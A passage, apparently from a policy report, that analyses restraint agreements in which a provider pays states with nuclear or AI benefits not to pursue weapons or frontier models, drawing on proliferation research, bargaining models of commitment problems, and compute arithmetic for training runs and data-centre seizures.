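Fuhrmann and Miller group states differently. A country that has trained its scientists abroad and received a research reactor counts as having had a good deal of nuclear help in Fuhrmann's data. In Miller's data, the same country has no energy programme, so it falls into the comparison group. Miller leaves out research reactors because his subject is electricity generation, so his measure excludes reactors like CIRUS, which produced the plutonium for India's test.

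Even nuclear power agreements are a different measure from power reactors. In his 2012 book *Atomic Assistance*, Fuhrmann separated the agreements by type and found that countries with nuclear energy agreements were also more likely to seek weapons. But Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed such agreements and never began to build a power reactor, including Libya, Iraq, Egypt, Syria and Algeria.

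Miller offers a political explanation for the difference. A power programme gives a state more technical capacity, but it also attracts foreign attention and makes the state depend on foreign suppliers. A training course or a small research reactor adds some of the capacity without much of the dependence. Suppliers can damage a state's economy by cutting off fuel for its power stations, but ending a cooperation agreement may do it very little harm. If Miller is right, smaller forms of assistance can be more dangerous because the recipient has less to lose by misusing them.

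### Who seeks help, and who gets it

States that already want a bomb may be more likely to seek civil nuclear help. If so, help and weapons programmes will be correlated even if the help does not cause the programmes.

Suppose there are 100 states. Ten secretly want a bomb, and half of those will start a weapons programme whatever happens. The other 90 never will. Suppliers help eight of the ten, including four that will start a programme, and 32 of the 90. Four of the 40 states that received help therefore start a programme (10%), compared with one of the 60 that did not (1.7%). Recipients appear six times as likely to start one, even though the help changed no state's decision.

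Fuhrmann himself found evidence of a similar pattern. States that were pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civil nuclear technology, and states that had legally renounced them were less likely. His explanation is that suppliers used nuclear help to strengthen allies and support states that shared their enemies, and such states often had their own reasons to want a bomb. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, a later study of the same data, he again found very little support for the idea that suppliers chose whom to help based on concern about the spread of weapons.

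Fuhrmann reports that the link between peaceful nuclear help and weapons remains when he allows for influence in both directions. Miller tries to address this by comparing each state's energy programme in one year with its decision about weapons in the next. This rules out some cases in which the weapons programme came first, but a government may want a bomb for years before it officially starts work on one. Sweden designed its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to lay the foundation for nuclear weapons, although it never started a full weapons programme.

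Selection could also make energy programmes look safer than they are, if suppliers refused power reactors to the most dangerous states. Miller found that suppliers had tried this with Libya and Iran, both of which had already started weapons programmes, and had succeeded only with Libya. States with energy programmes also did not seem generally easier to put pressure on. They traded less openly than other states and were less likely to receive American aid, although they were more likely to have allies with nuclear weapons. Some doubt will remain because nobody can assign reactors to countries at random.

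In these data, suppliers seldom gave nuclear help as a reward for giving up weapons, since states that had renounced them were less likely to receive it. The studies therefore estimate what happened when suppliers helped states largely for strategic reasons. They do not directly test a restraint agreement in which help depends on compliance and ends if the recipient breaks its promise.

### How help makes a programme easier to see

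Miller argues that building power reactors makes a parallel weapons programme harder to hide. A state that builds them buys equipment and materials from foreign firms, which gives intelligence agencies chances to watch or infiltrate its programme. It also has large, visible sites and known specialists, and international inspectors usually visit its main facilities.

To test this, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking nuclear weapons. American analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 14.8% of the assessments of countries with an energy programme, against 51.5% for the others. But they were not much more accurate about the countries with energy programmes, because they overestimated the weapons programme in 48.1% of those assessments, against 15.2% for the others. The sample may be skewed, since governments choose which assessments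 to declassify and may keep their worst underestimates secret.

Iraq shows how a state can escape attention by avoiding the civil route. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then acquired enrichment technology largely in secret. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency reported that it could not identify a weapons programme, and judged that Iraq's chances of a bomb by the 1990s depended on getting a reactor from abroad. Iraq was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon when its programme was dismantled after the 1991 Gulf War. A supplier that withholds civil help may therefore slow a determined state, but it also loses sight of some of what that state is doing.

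States that pursued weapons while they had a nuclear energy programme were also more likely to face sanctions. The United States imposed sanctions on them in 29% of the years in which they were pursuing weapons, compared with 8.9% for states without an energy programme. Sanctions did not always stop a weapons programme, but Miller argues that they could slow it down and allow time for a new leader to take power or for the state's security to improve.

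### How help creates dependence

An energy programme also gives sanctions more force. Most power reactors use ordinary water and need enriched uranium fuel. When Miller wrote, only 12 countries made fuel rods for them, while 31 had operating nuclear energy programmes. A state that relied on imported fuel could lose much of its electricity if it broke its promises. Enriching its own uranium would reduce that dependence but invite suspicion.

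Taiwan began a weapons programme and, soon afterwards, an energy programme that relied on American fuel. In 1977 its officials met to discuss American demands about its nuclear work. Most argued that Taiwan had to comply, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar pressure. The United States threatened to cut off the country's nuclear supplies, and Canada threatened to block the purchase of power reactors unless South Korea agreed not to build a reprocessing plant. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

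These were favourable cases for the United States because it also protected both countries and could threaten to abandon them. Miller accepts that these threats played a key part. The prospect of losing nuclear fuel also helped, but we cannot tell from these cases whether it would have been enough on its own.

In Sweden, foreign technology made a weapons programme harder. Sweden originally planned to use reactors that ran on natural uranium to generate electricity, with plutonium for weapons as a by-product. But the heavy water for these reactors came from the United States, and using it for weapons would have violated the spirit of Sweden's agreement with Washington. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that reactors using ordinary water and enriched fuel made more financial sense. Those reactors produced lower-quality plutonium, and buying American fuel for them meant accepting American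 inspections. The United States kept the price of the fuel low to encourage countries to choose these reactors.

Alexander Montgomery, a critic of the research linking nuclear assistance to weapons, makes a similar point in a 2013 chapter, *Stop Helping Me*, arguing that foreign assistance can impede a nuclear programme. Sweden's experience suggests this can happen when a cheap import replaces a domestic technology that would have been more useful for weapons. Hymans found another way in Yugoslavia, where the best scientists used their foreign ties to leave. Neither effect is inevitable, and a state can buy imports while still working on the military technology at home.

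Dependence also works only if suppliers are willing to cut off a state they have reasons to support. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all got the bomb while they had energy programmes. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions. It imposed them on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but later waived them for other strategic reasons. South Africa's leaders thought they would face sanctions over apartheid whether or not they gave up the bomb.

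Suppliers also have to act together. In 2017, only four of the 60 power reactors under construction worldwide were American exports, and Russia had become the dominant exporter. The United States could still threaten to withhold trade, finance or military protection, but a recipient with another source of fuel had less reason to fear losing American supplies.

### Type of aid, threats and dependence

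The evidence is strongest against help with enrichment and reprocessing. Kroenig found that sensitive assistance raised the chance of getting a bomb, while Brown and Kaplow found that IAEA help with the fuel cycle raised the chance of seeking one. They studied different programmes of help, and there is a clear technical reason why both should be right. The case against training and research reactors relies more on Fuhrmann's study of nuclear cooperation agreements and is more open to the objection that states with weapons ambitions seek more help. Power reactors have the weakest statistical link to weapons, but they also come with the most inspection and the most dependence on suppliers. A supplier that provides the technology without those restraints cannot count on the same result.

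The recipient's security may matter as much as the type of help. Suppose a bomb programme would take a state 10 units of effort from scratch, or 6 after years of civil nuclear help. A state with no serious enemies would put in at most 2 units, so it would not start in either case. A state with a hostile neighbour would put in up to 8, so it would start only if it had received help. A state that fears for its survival would put in up to 12, so it would start even without help. Help changes only the second state's decision, which would explain why Fuhrmann found the greatest danger among threatened states, although the most desperate may not need help. The threat may also arise after the help, as it did in Pakistan, which decided to seek a bomb after losing a war.

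Dependence can restrain even a threatened state, but the evidence comes mainly from a few countries friendly to the United States. Miller's figures show that states with energy programmes faced sanctions more often. They do not measure how much the fear of losing fuel deterred other states from starting a weapons programme.

A state that has not built nuclear weapons may still have moved closer to being able to build them. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of them had energy programmes. He argues that several of these states, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, might well have built weapons if the United States had not detected their efforts or threatened them with sanctions. If so, their restraint depends partly on continued outside pressure, and if that pressure stopped, they could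 build a bomb sooner than a state without such facilities.

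## Why is a promise of restraint not enough once the recipient has grown stronger?

A recipient can sign a restraint agreement in good faith and still have good reason to leave it ten years later, once the provider's benefits have shortened its breakout time. No court or police force can enforce the agreement. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a party cannot credibly promise not to exploit its later strength. They developed the idea to explain wars, but it also applies to payments for restraint.

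### Bargains that both sides want and cannot keep

War is costly, so some settlement would always leave both sides better off than fighting would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is that they hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve. But he showed that bargaining can also break down between two governments that know everything about each other.

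Fearon imagines two states that divide something valuable every year. One is growing, and from next year it will be more likely to win a war. It would like to promise not to raise its demands, but once it is stronger it can ask for more, and the declining state will give way to avoid fighting on worse terms. The declining state can foresee this. The most the rising state can offer to prevent an attack now is everything there is to divide this year, and that may not make up for the smaller shares the declining state will get in later years. The declining state may therefore attack while its chances are still good.

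Suppose the stakes are worth 1 a year. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war this year, and p₂ its chance from next year on. Let c be the declining state's cost of fighting, and δ the discount factor, which is what a unit received next year is worth today. The declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Neither state has to be greedy or mistaken for this to happen. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack. In 1914 German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia could have promised to hold back, but Fearon thinks such a deal was so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but Fearon doesn't claim that it caused the First World War by itself, since they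 seem to have hoped that Russia would give way.

Both states would prefer a reliable guarantee to fighting, but *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both know any guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

In a restraint agreement, the recipient is the rising state and the provider is the declining one. The provider has reason to worry even if it fully trusts the recipient's present government, because any later government would inherit the same opportunities, as the Islamic Republic did in Iran. The recipient may not even need to break out. Once it is a few months from a frontier model, it can ask for more money or trade concessions and hint that it will break out if refused.

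The provider also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to refuse all such demands, whatever the consequences, the recipient would gain much less from its new strength. But when the demand comes, giving a little more will probably look better than a confrontation.

### How large and how fast the shift must be

Most shifts in power do not lead to war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that they do when power shifts too far in too short a time. He identified this as the common cause of several apparently different kinds of war, including preventive wars and wars over strategic territory.

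In his model, two actors divide a stream of benefits worth 1 a year. The whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ) today. At time t, actor 1 could use force to secure a payoff of M₁(t), and actor 2 could secure M₂(t). Force destroys some of the benefits, so these two payoffs add up to less than B. The remainder is the surplus the actors can share by staying at peace.

Now suppose actor 1 will be stronger next year. To keep the peace this year, it can offer actor 2 all of this year's benefits. But it cannot credibly promise to accept less than M₁(t+1) from next year on, because by then it could get that much by force. Its best credible offer is therefore worth 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If actor 2 can get more than that by fighting now, it will fight. Rearranging the terms gives Powell's condition:

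δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much actor 1's power grows in one period, and the right side is the surplus from peace. Bargaining fails when the growth is larger than the surplus.

For example, suppose δ is 0.9, so the stream is worth 10, and war destroys a fifth of it. If actor 1 has a 30% chance of winning this year, it can secure 2.4 by force and actor 2 can secure 5.6, which leaves a surplus of 2. If actor 1's chance rises to 60% next year, the left side is 1.92 and the two can still reach a deal, but if it rises to 65%, the left side is 2.28 and they can't. If the chance instead rises to 65% over seven years, by five percentage points a year, the left side never exceeds 0.12 and peace is easy to maintain.

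How much a war would destroy also matters. If it destroyed only a tenth of the benefits, a rise from 30% to 46% in one year would be enough to cause one.

By this reasoning, a provider should worry most about benefits that shorten breakout time suddenly. Training courses build a workforce over many years, but a shipment of chips to a state that already has engineers, data and power could remove several years of breakout time at once.

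### When the payment itself causes the shift

In Fearon's 1995 model, the shift in power comes from outside the bargain, for example from faster economic growth, but in a restraint agreement some of it comes from the benefits the recipient is given. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) contains the closest theoretical model.

Two states bargain over territory, which is valuable in itself and helps its owner win wars. In each round, state 1 proposes a division, and state 2 either accepts it or fights. State 1's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round. A concession to state 1 therefore makes it stronger in the next round, when it can demand more.

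Fearon found that state 2 never fights, even though it can see where this leads, as long as small transfers of territory cause only small changes in power. State 1 asks for so little each time that state 2 would always rather concede than fight. Suppose each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, δ is 0.9, and a war would harm state 2 as much as losing one round's enjoyment of all the territory. State 1 then takes 1% of the territory in each round. If territory had no effect on power, state 1 would take 10% at the start and stop there. Because state 2 fears growing weaker, it concedes much more slowly, but it keeps conceding. Starting from an even split, state 2 would disappear after about fifty peaceful rounds.

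This kind of peace should not reassure a provider much. A series of small concessions, each easier than a confrontation, could still leave the recipient close to having a frontier model.

If a little extra territory greatly improves a state's odds of victory, the larger state gradually takes over the smaller one, but if it improves them only slightly, the two settle into a stable balance. Nobody has established which pattern better describes AI capacity.

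In Fearon's model, war can break out if a concession makes the recipient's power jump. A river crossing or mountain pass may give its new owner such a military advantage that even a small concession is too dangerous. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns did not trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union went to war.

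Powell objects that war breaks out too easily in Fearon's model. Even a tiny jump in power can cause a war between states that care enough about the future, because they suffer the losses of war only once and enjoy the gains for ever. Powell assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fixed share of the benefits. If that share is a fifth, very patient states fight only if the jump is at least 25 percentage points. A provider can probably tolerate many small improvements in a recipient's capacity, but a delivery that supplies the last missing input is more likely to produce a jump large enough to matter.

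Unlike state 2, which can give up only territory, a provider can offer medicines or roads. These bring the recipient no closer to a frontier model unless they free up its own money for one. The problem arises when the recipient insists on capacity or a rival provider offers it.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how capacity-building aid changes a recipient's decision. The provider gives a benefit worth b at the start of each year while the recipient complies. If the recipient breaks out, the benefits stop, and T years later it has a frontier model worth W. b and W are in the same units, and δ is again the yearly discount factor. Complying forever is worth b/(1 − δ), while breaking out now is worth δᵀW.

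If δ is 0.9, W is 100, T is eight years and b is 5, complying forever is worth 5/0.1 = 50, while breaking out is worth 0.9⁸ × 100, or about 43. The recipient therefore prefers to comply, and the agreement looks sound when it is signed.

But suppose each year of aid shortens breakout time by one year. After one year, T is seven and breaking out is worth 47.8, still slightly less than complying. After two years, T is six and breaking out is worth 53.1. The recipient now does better by breaking out, even though the provider has delivered everything it promised.

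The recipient would do even better by waiting. If it breaks out today, it has a frontier model in eight years. If it takes the aid for three years first, it breaks out with T at five, and the model still arrives eight years from now. Waiting therefore doesn't delay the model, and the recipient collects another payment each year. Its best plan is to take eight years of aid, worth 28.5, and then break out when T reaches zero. A frontier model that arrives in eight years is worth 43.0 today, so the whole plan is worth 71.5. A recipient that looks ahead would choose this plan on the day of signing, and for eight years it would look exactly like a state that meant to comply forever.

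Building the recipient's capacity more slowly only delays the breakout. If each year of aid shortened breakout time by only six months, the recipient would take the aid for sixteen years and then break out. That plan is worth 59.3 to the recipient, more than the 50 it would get from complying.

What matters is how short the aid can eventually make the breakout time. Call this minimum Tmin. The recipient keeps to the agreement only if the remaining payments are worth at least as much as breaking out at that point:

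b/(1 − δ) ≥ δ^Tmin × W

The condition is the same if the plan is checked from the first day, because the recipient gets the same aid before Tmin whether it then stays or leaves. The table shows the smallest yearly benefit that satisfies this condition. The last column repeats the calculation for a less patient government, which values next year's benefits at 80% of this year's.

| Shortest breakout time the aid can produce (years) | Value of breaking out then, δ = 0.9 | Yearly benefit needed, δ = 0.9 | Yearly benefit needed, δ = 0.8 |
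|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 47.8 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 53.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 65.6 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 81.0 | 8.1 | 12.8 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

A benefit of 5 is enough if the aid can never shorten breakout time to less than seven years, but the provider has to provide a benefit of 10 if the aid can reduce it to zero.

In the table, an impatient government needs a slightly smaller payment than a patient one when a frontier model is seven years away, because it cares less about a model that distant, but it needs twice as much when the model is available immediately. A provider that pays 10 a year to a patient government with a breakout time of zero could therefore lose the agreement if the next election or coup brings in an impatient one. An agreement that keeps breakout time at seven years would survive the same change of government.

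These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. It holds W fixed, although the value of a frontier model could fall if many other states had one, or rise if AI became decisive in war. It treats T as certain, though neither side would know it exactly. It omits two things that would make breaking out less attractive: sanctions, and the disruption to any hospitals or ministries that relied on the provider's systems. It also assumes that the recipient wants a frontier model enough to build one unless it is offered benefits not to, which may not be true of many states.

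### Can the payments grow with the recipient's strength?

The obvious reply is that the provider can offer more as the recipient becomes more capable. The political scientist William Spaniel has developed this idea for nuclear weapons. In *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?* (2019), he objects to theories that explain proliferation only by whether a state can afford a bomb and build it without being attacked. When a state can do both, he points out, its rivals have a reason to offer concessions to make it stop.

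*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019), another chapter of the same book, sets out when such concessions work. A state does not build weapons if doing so would bring a preventive war. It also does not build if the programme is too expensive, so nobody has to pay it to refrain. Between these extremes, the other state offers concessions that match the value of the programme, and the potential builder accepts them at once. The deal lasts because the builder will start its programme if the concessions stop. Both sides also gain because they can divide what the programme would have cost.

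In the worked example, Spaniel's solution has the provider pay 5 a year for the first eight years and 10 a year after that. This is worth 71.5 to the recipient, as much as it would get by taking the aid and then breaking out, so it has no reason to break out. The provider could have secured the same restraint for 50 by offering benefits that built no capacity. It pays 21.5 more because its aid made the recipient stronger. If breaking out would also cost the recipient 20 in construction and lost trade, the provider would need to pay only 8 a year from the ninth year on, because the agreement saves the recipient that cost.

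A promise to double the payments later answers the objection that no bargain is possible, but only if the recipient believes in the early years that the provider will keep it. If preventing a breakout is worth only 8 a year to the provider, the provider will not pay 10, and a recipient that knows this will leave once its breakout time is short enough. If preventing a breakout is worth 15 a year, the provider has good reason to pay, because the recipient could break out as soon as the payments stopped.

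The promise is therefore credible only as long as the recipient's threat is credible. Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), the abstract of a talk on the same theory, points out that a state may build nuclear weapons now if it expects to lose the ability later. Once it has lost that ability, its rivals have no reason to keep providing benefits.

AI capacity may be especially vulnerable to this problem because chips wear out and go out of date. Suppose a recipient has reached a breakout time of zero and receives 10 a year. In four years its hardware will be obsolete and its breakout time will return to eight years, at which point the provider could keep it in the agreement for only 4.3 a year. If the recipient expects the provider to cut its payments to that level, complying is worth about 63 and breaking out now is worth 100. The recipient might stay if the provider replaced the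 old chips, but that would also preserve the recipient's ability to break out. So a recipient that distrusts the provider's promise has a reason to ask for replacement chips, the kind of benefit that worries the provider most.

The other reply is that a provider may need only build the recipient's capacity slowly, since Fearon and Powell also found that states can settle gradual shifts in power peacefully. Building slowly would help by giving the two sides time to adjust their terms. But in Fearon's 1996 model, one side keeps the peace by making further concessions, so a restraint agreement that survives this way requires the provider to offer more and more. In the worked example, a recipient can also wait sixteen years for slow aid to take effect if the payments never rise.

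Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025) are more optimistic in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*. They find that a grand bargain is possible where earlier models predicted only war, whether power shifts quickly or slowly. In such a bargain, the declining state buys the rising state's restraint and backs the deal with a threat of war. They reason that a war and a grand bargain both stop power from shifting, so a declining state would consider them under the same conditions. They think the end of the Great Game, the long rivalry between Britain and Russia in Asia, fits this pattern.

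A provider of AI benefits could follow the same approach only if it could credibly threaten to punish a breach and could stop the shift in power. Benefits that build frontier capacity keep that shift going, so a grand bargain of this kind would work better with cash, medicine or access to a finished model.

### What the provider may do first

A provider that ends the aid early to prevent a breakout may cause one. In the worked example, if the provider stopped paying after one year, when breakout time had fallen to seven years, the recipient would have no future payments to lose. Complying would be worth zero and breaking out would be worth 47.8, so the recipient would break out. The provider would do better to keep paying 5 a year in a form that builds no further capacity. Complying would then be worth 50, and the agreement would hold.

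Expecting a cut-off can also make the recipient hurry. Suppose it believes that the provider will end all aid once the recipient's breakout time falls to four years. It can take three years of aid and then start its breakout, with five years still needed to finish, a plan worth 56.6 to the recipient. The frontier model still arrives eight years after signing, as it would under the more patient plan. The recipient therefore gives up only the later payments by hurrying, but the provider loses five years of compliance.

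A threat to stop the breakout itself works better. Suppose the provider or another state has a one-in-five chance of stopping it in each year before the frontier model is finished, and a recipient that is stopped gets nothing. With eight years to go, breaking out is then worth only 7.2, because the recipient would probably fail. With three years to go it is worth 37.3, still less than the 50 from complying, and with two years to go it is worth 51.8. A yearly benefit of 5 is now enough to keep the recipient complying as long as breakout time stays at three years or more, compared with seven without the threat. But the threat deters less as breakout time gets shorter, so a patient recipient has more reason than before to wait until it can finish quickly.

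The threat can also come from a state that has no part in the agreement. France sold Iraq a research reactor known as Osirak. The deal satisfied both countries, but Israel did not trust Iraq's promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it had started operating. The Israeli government argued that it could not wait any longer because bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

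Iraq kept its engineers, though, and continued its programme in secret. A preventive attack on an AI programme could have the same limits. Bombs can destroy a data centre, but the people who ran it may still know how to train a model, and the next data centre may be harder to find.

Opinions differ widely on whether advanced AI would provoke such attacks. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems. Others consider such a war unlikely. The theory can explain why a state might attack, but judging the probability also requires some estimate of how large the shift in power would be and how much the attacker would lose.

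A recipient that fears a cut-off or an attack can also try to reassure the other side. Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to give away some of its new strength. European great powers did something similar when they took territory and let their rivals make compensating gains. A recipient might export its used chips or accept a limit on how many it holds.

A rising state might even turn down a profitable opportunity to avoid provoking a declining rival. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) models a rising state that can remove its trade barriers, which would enrich both sides. Removing them would also give the declining state a larger market to gain from winning a trade war, so it may start one before it grows any weaker. The rising state may therefore keep its barriers and accept the loss. This works only if the expected shift in power is large, the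 barriers do enough damage to make victory unrewarding, and the rising state prefers a poorer peace to a trade war. Liu and Wen apply the argument to China, which they think became a more tempting target for a trade war after it opened its market when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. The barriers in the model make victory worth less but don't slow the shift in power. A state that attacked an AI programme would probably want to destroy it rather than take over a market, so reducing the value of victory would offer less protection. Limits on the recipient's own capacity are likely to be more reassuring.

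### Aid that draws a state into the race

The recipient discussed so far has wanted a frontier model from the start. A state that is far behind may not plan to build one, because it would probably spend a great deal and still lose the race. Sharing technology can change this, as Dennis and colleagues warned. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe studied the same question in a 2022 model of technology races.

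The worked example shows this effect if a frontier programme costs 45 at the start. With a breakout time of eight years, the frontier model is worth 43 today, so the state would lose 2 by trying to break out and stays out without being paid. One year of capacity-building aid shortens the breakout time to seven years. This raises the model's value today to 47.8, so the state would gain 2.8 by entering the race. The provider now has to pay for restraint it previously got for free. If further aid cut the breakout time to zero, the provider would have to pay 5.5 a year.

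How long aid stays safe depends on how far the recipient is from breakout when the aid begins. A state with a breakout time of twenty years could receive twelve years of the same aid before a frontier programme became worthwhile. Sharing with the least advanced countries may therefore be safe for a long time, but the same help could almost immediately tempt states just behind the leaders to break out, and those are the states whose restraint a provider most wants.

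If a laggard does enter, the leader may respond by moving faster and testing its models less carefully. The transfer could then increase the danger even if the laggard never catches up.

### The leader's own promise

Recipients have to worry about the provider's future strength as well. A state that gives up frontier AI while the provider keeps developing it will grow weaker relative to the provider. Even if both sides mean well today, a much stronger provider could later end the payments or do something worse.

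Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study an extreme version of this problem. They consider a future in which the United States might gain enough of an advantage from AI to threaten the survival of other countries. They are not certain this is possible, but rivals who believed it was might attack first. In their sense of "restraint", the United States would have frontier AI, rather than forgo it, but would show that it did not intend to use the technology to destroy other states.

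It is hard for a government to show that it will keep its promise once it has far more power, because its present behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do then. A large financial penalty for breaking the promise might look trivial if AI had made the country many times richer. Its leaders or their aims may also change. Patell and Guest note that standard models of signalling between states assume fixed preferences, so a signal that looks convincing in those models may not reassure a rival that expects different leaders in ten years.

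The leader could commit itself by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Governments often rely on such promises, but Patell and Guest think one would be weak here. The promise would be convincing only if the embarrassment outweighed everything that even an aggressive leader could gain by exploiting its advantage. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other states would normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, but that matters much less to a country that no longer needs them.

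A stronger option is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that would make it very difficult or impossible for the leader to threaten others' survival. Some of the technology this might require does not yet exist. The leader's companies also complicate any guarantee, because other countries may not distinguish them from the state. For example, Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American power.

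Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme cases. If rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States would abuse it, modest reassurance may be enough to keep them from attacking. The Cold War offers a precedent, since the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war.

They add that a leader's promise may not have to last for ever, because its rivals may expect to catch up in AI eventually. This is less reassuring to a state in a restraint agreement, which has agreed not to catch up and so needs the provider's promise to last as long as its own. If it doubts that promise, it has a reason to keep its breakout time short as insurance, which the provider will find hard to distinguish from preparations to break out.

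## How much closer to a frontier model do chips and cloud credits bring a state?

Compute is the easiest AI benefit to measure. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are physical objects, so a supplier can count and withhold them, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. A provider can therefore estimate how much a shipment of chips would help a recipient that already had the staff, data and electricity to use them.

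### How long a training run takes

Training a model requires a certain number of arithmetic operations, and the time it takes follows from a simple formula:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. A well-run cluster might reach 40%.

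The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. With 100,000 of them, the run would take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

With 10,000 chips it would take about four years.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, are more than twice as fast, so 100,000 of them could train Grok 4 in about two months. But Grok 4 is no longer a frontier model, and developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train their latest models. If a frontier model of late 2026 took ten times as many operations as Grok 4, 100,000 H200s would need four years to train it.

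The final run also uses only part of the compute a developer needs. Developers first test ideas in many smaller experiments, and some large runs fail. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers. If this other work took twice as much compute as the final run, the total time would rise from 145 days to about 14 months.

The same formula applies to cloud credits. At $2 an hour per chip, $100 million in credits buys 50 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 but a seventh of its estimate for Grok 4. A run on the scale of Grok 4 would cost nearly $700 million. Rental prices vary with the chip and the length of the contract, and at $3 an hour the same credits would buy a third less computation.

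The faster the recipient can spend the credits, the less time the cloud provider has to notice a forbidden training run. If the recipient can rent 100,000 chips at once, it can use up the whole $100 million in three weeks. If it can rent only 1,000 at a time, the credits last almost six years.

### Four ways to supply compute

A provider can give the recipient chips outright, let a foreign company build a data centre on the recipient's soil, offer credits for a cloud service abroad, or reserve capacity for running existing models. All four can use identical chips, but they differ greatly in what the recipient keeps after a breach.

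| Form of compute | Who holds the hardware | What the recipient can do with it | What survives a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips the recipient owns | The recipient | Train or run any model | The chips, until they fail or become obsolete |
| Foreign-owned data centre on its soil | A foreign company, within reach of the recipient's police and army | Whatever the contract allows | The chips, if the state seizes them in working order |
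| Remote cloud credits | A company abroad | Train or run models, up to the value of the credits | Models and data it has already downloaded |
| Capacity reserved for existing models | Usually the provider or a cloud company | Use finished models | Very little, if the hardware is abroad |

A provider can cancel unspent cloud credits, but it cannot take back a model that the recipient has already trained with spent credits and copied to its own computers. The recipient could keep running that model on far fewer chips than it needed for training.

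Reserved capacity can be valuable without bringing a state much closer to a frontier model. Suppose a provider sets aside 10,000 chips to run a model that needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce each token. Running models usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, so assume 10% utilisation. The chips could then produce five million tokens a second. That would be about 8,600 tokens a day, or roughly 6,000 words, for each person in a country of 50 million.

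However, the chips that run models can generally train them as well. The reservation limits how the recipient may use the hardware, and the provider can enforce that limit most easily in its own territory. If the 10,000 chips were in the recipient's capital, the recipient could seize the data centre and break its promise about how the chips would be used.

### What a state gets by seizing a data centre

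A government that seizes a foreign-owned data centre by force still needs electricity, cooling, spare parts, software and people who can run it before the cluster will work. It may already control the electricity. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, state-backed bodies plan power generation, transmission and much of the demand together, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

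Spare parts are harder to get. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's advanced chips, and a state under sanctions could not simply order replacements. It could take parts from broken machines to repair others, but the cluster would shrink. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, 100,000 would fall to about 59,000 after five years.

The owner might also have time to lock the accounts, erase the management software and delete any models stored on site. The state would then have to rebuild these systems without the manufacturer's help, which it could do only if the chips contained no controls that disabled them and it had engineers able to do the work.

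Suppose the state seizes 100,000 chips, spends six months getting the cluster running again, loses a tenth of the chips and reaches a utilisation of only 25%. A training run the size of Grok 4's would then take about 257 days, and the state would have its model about 14 months after the seizure, compared with five months for an experienced operator. If experiments and reinforcement learning tripled the compute it needed, the wait would be over two and a half years. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that other states would have many months to respond to a seizure. They would also know about it from the first day, whereas a state that already owned its chips could begin in secret.

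### How quickly seized or retained chips fall behind

Chips lose value even if they keep working, because a state cut off from new ones has to compete with developers that can buy them. The H200s that American companies were selling to China in 2026 were already two generations behind Rubin, Nvidia's leading family, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

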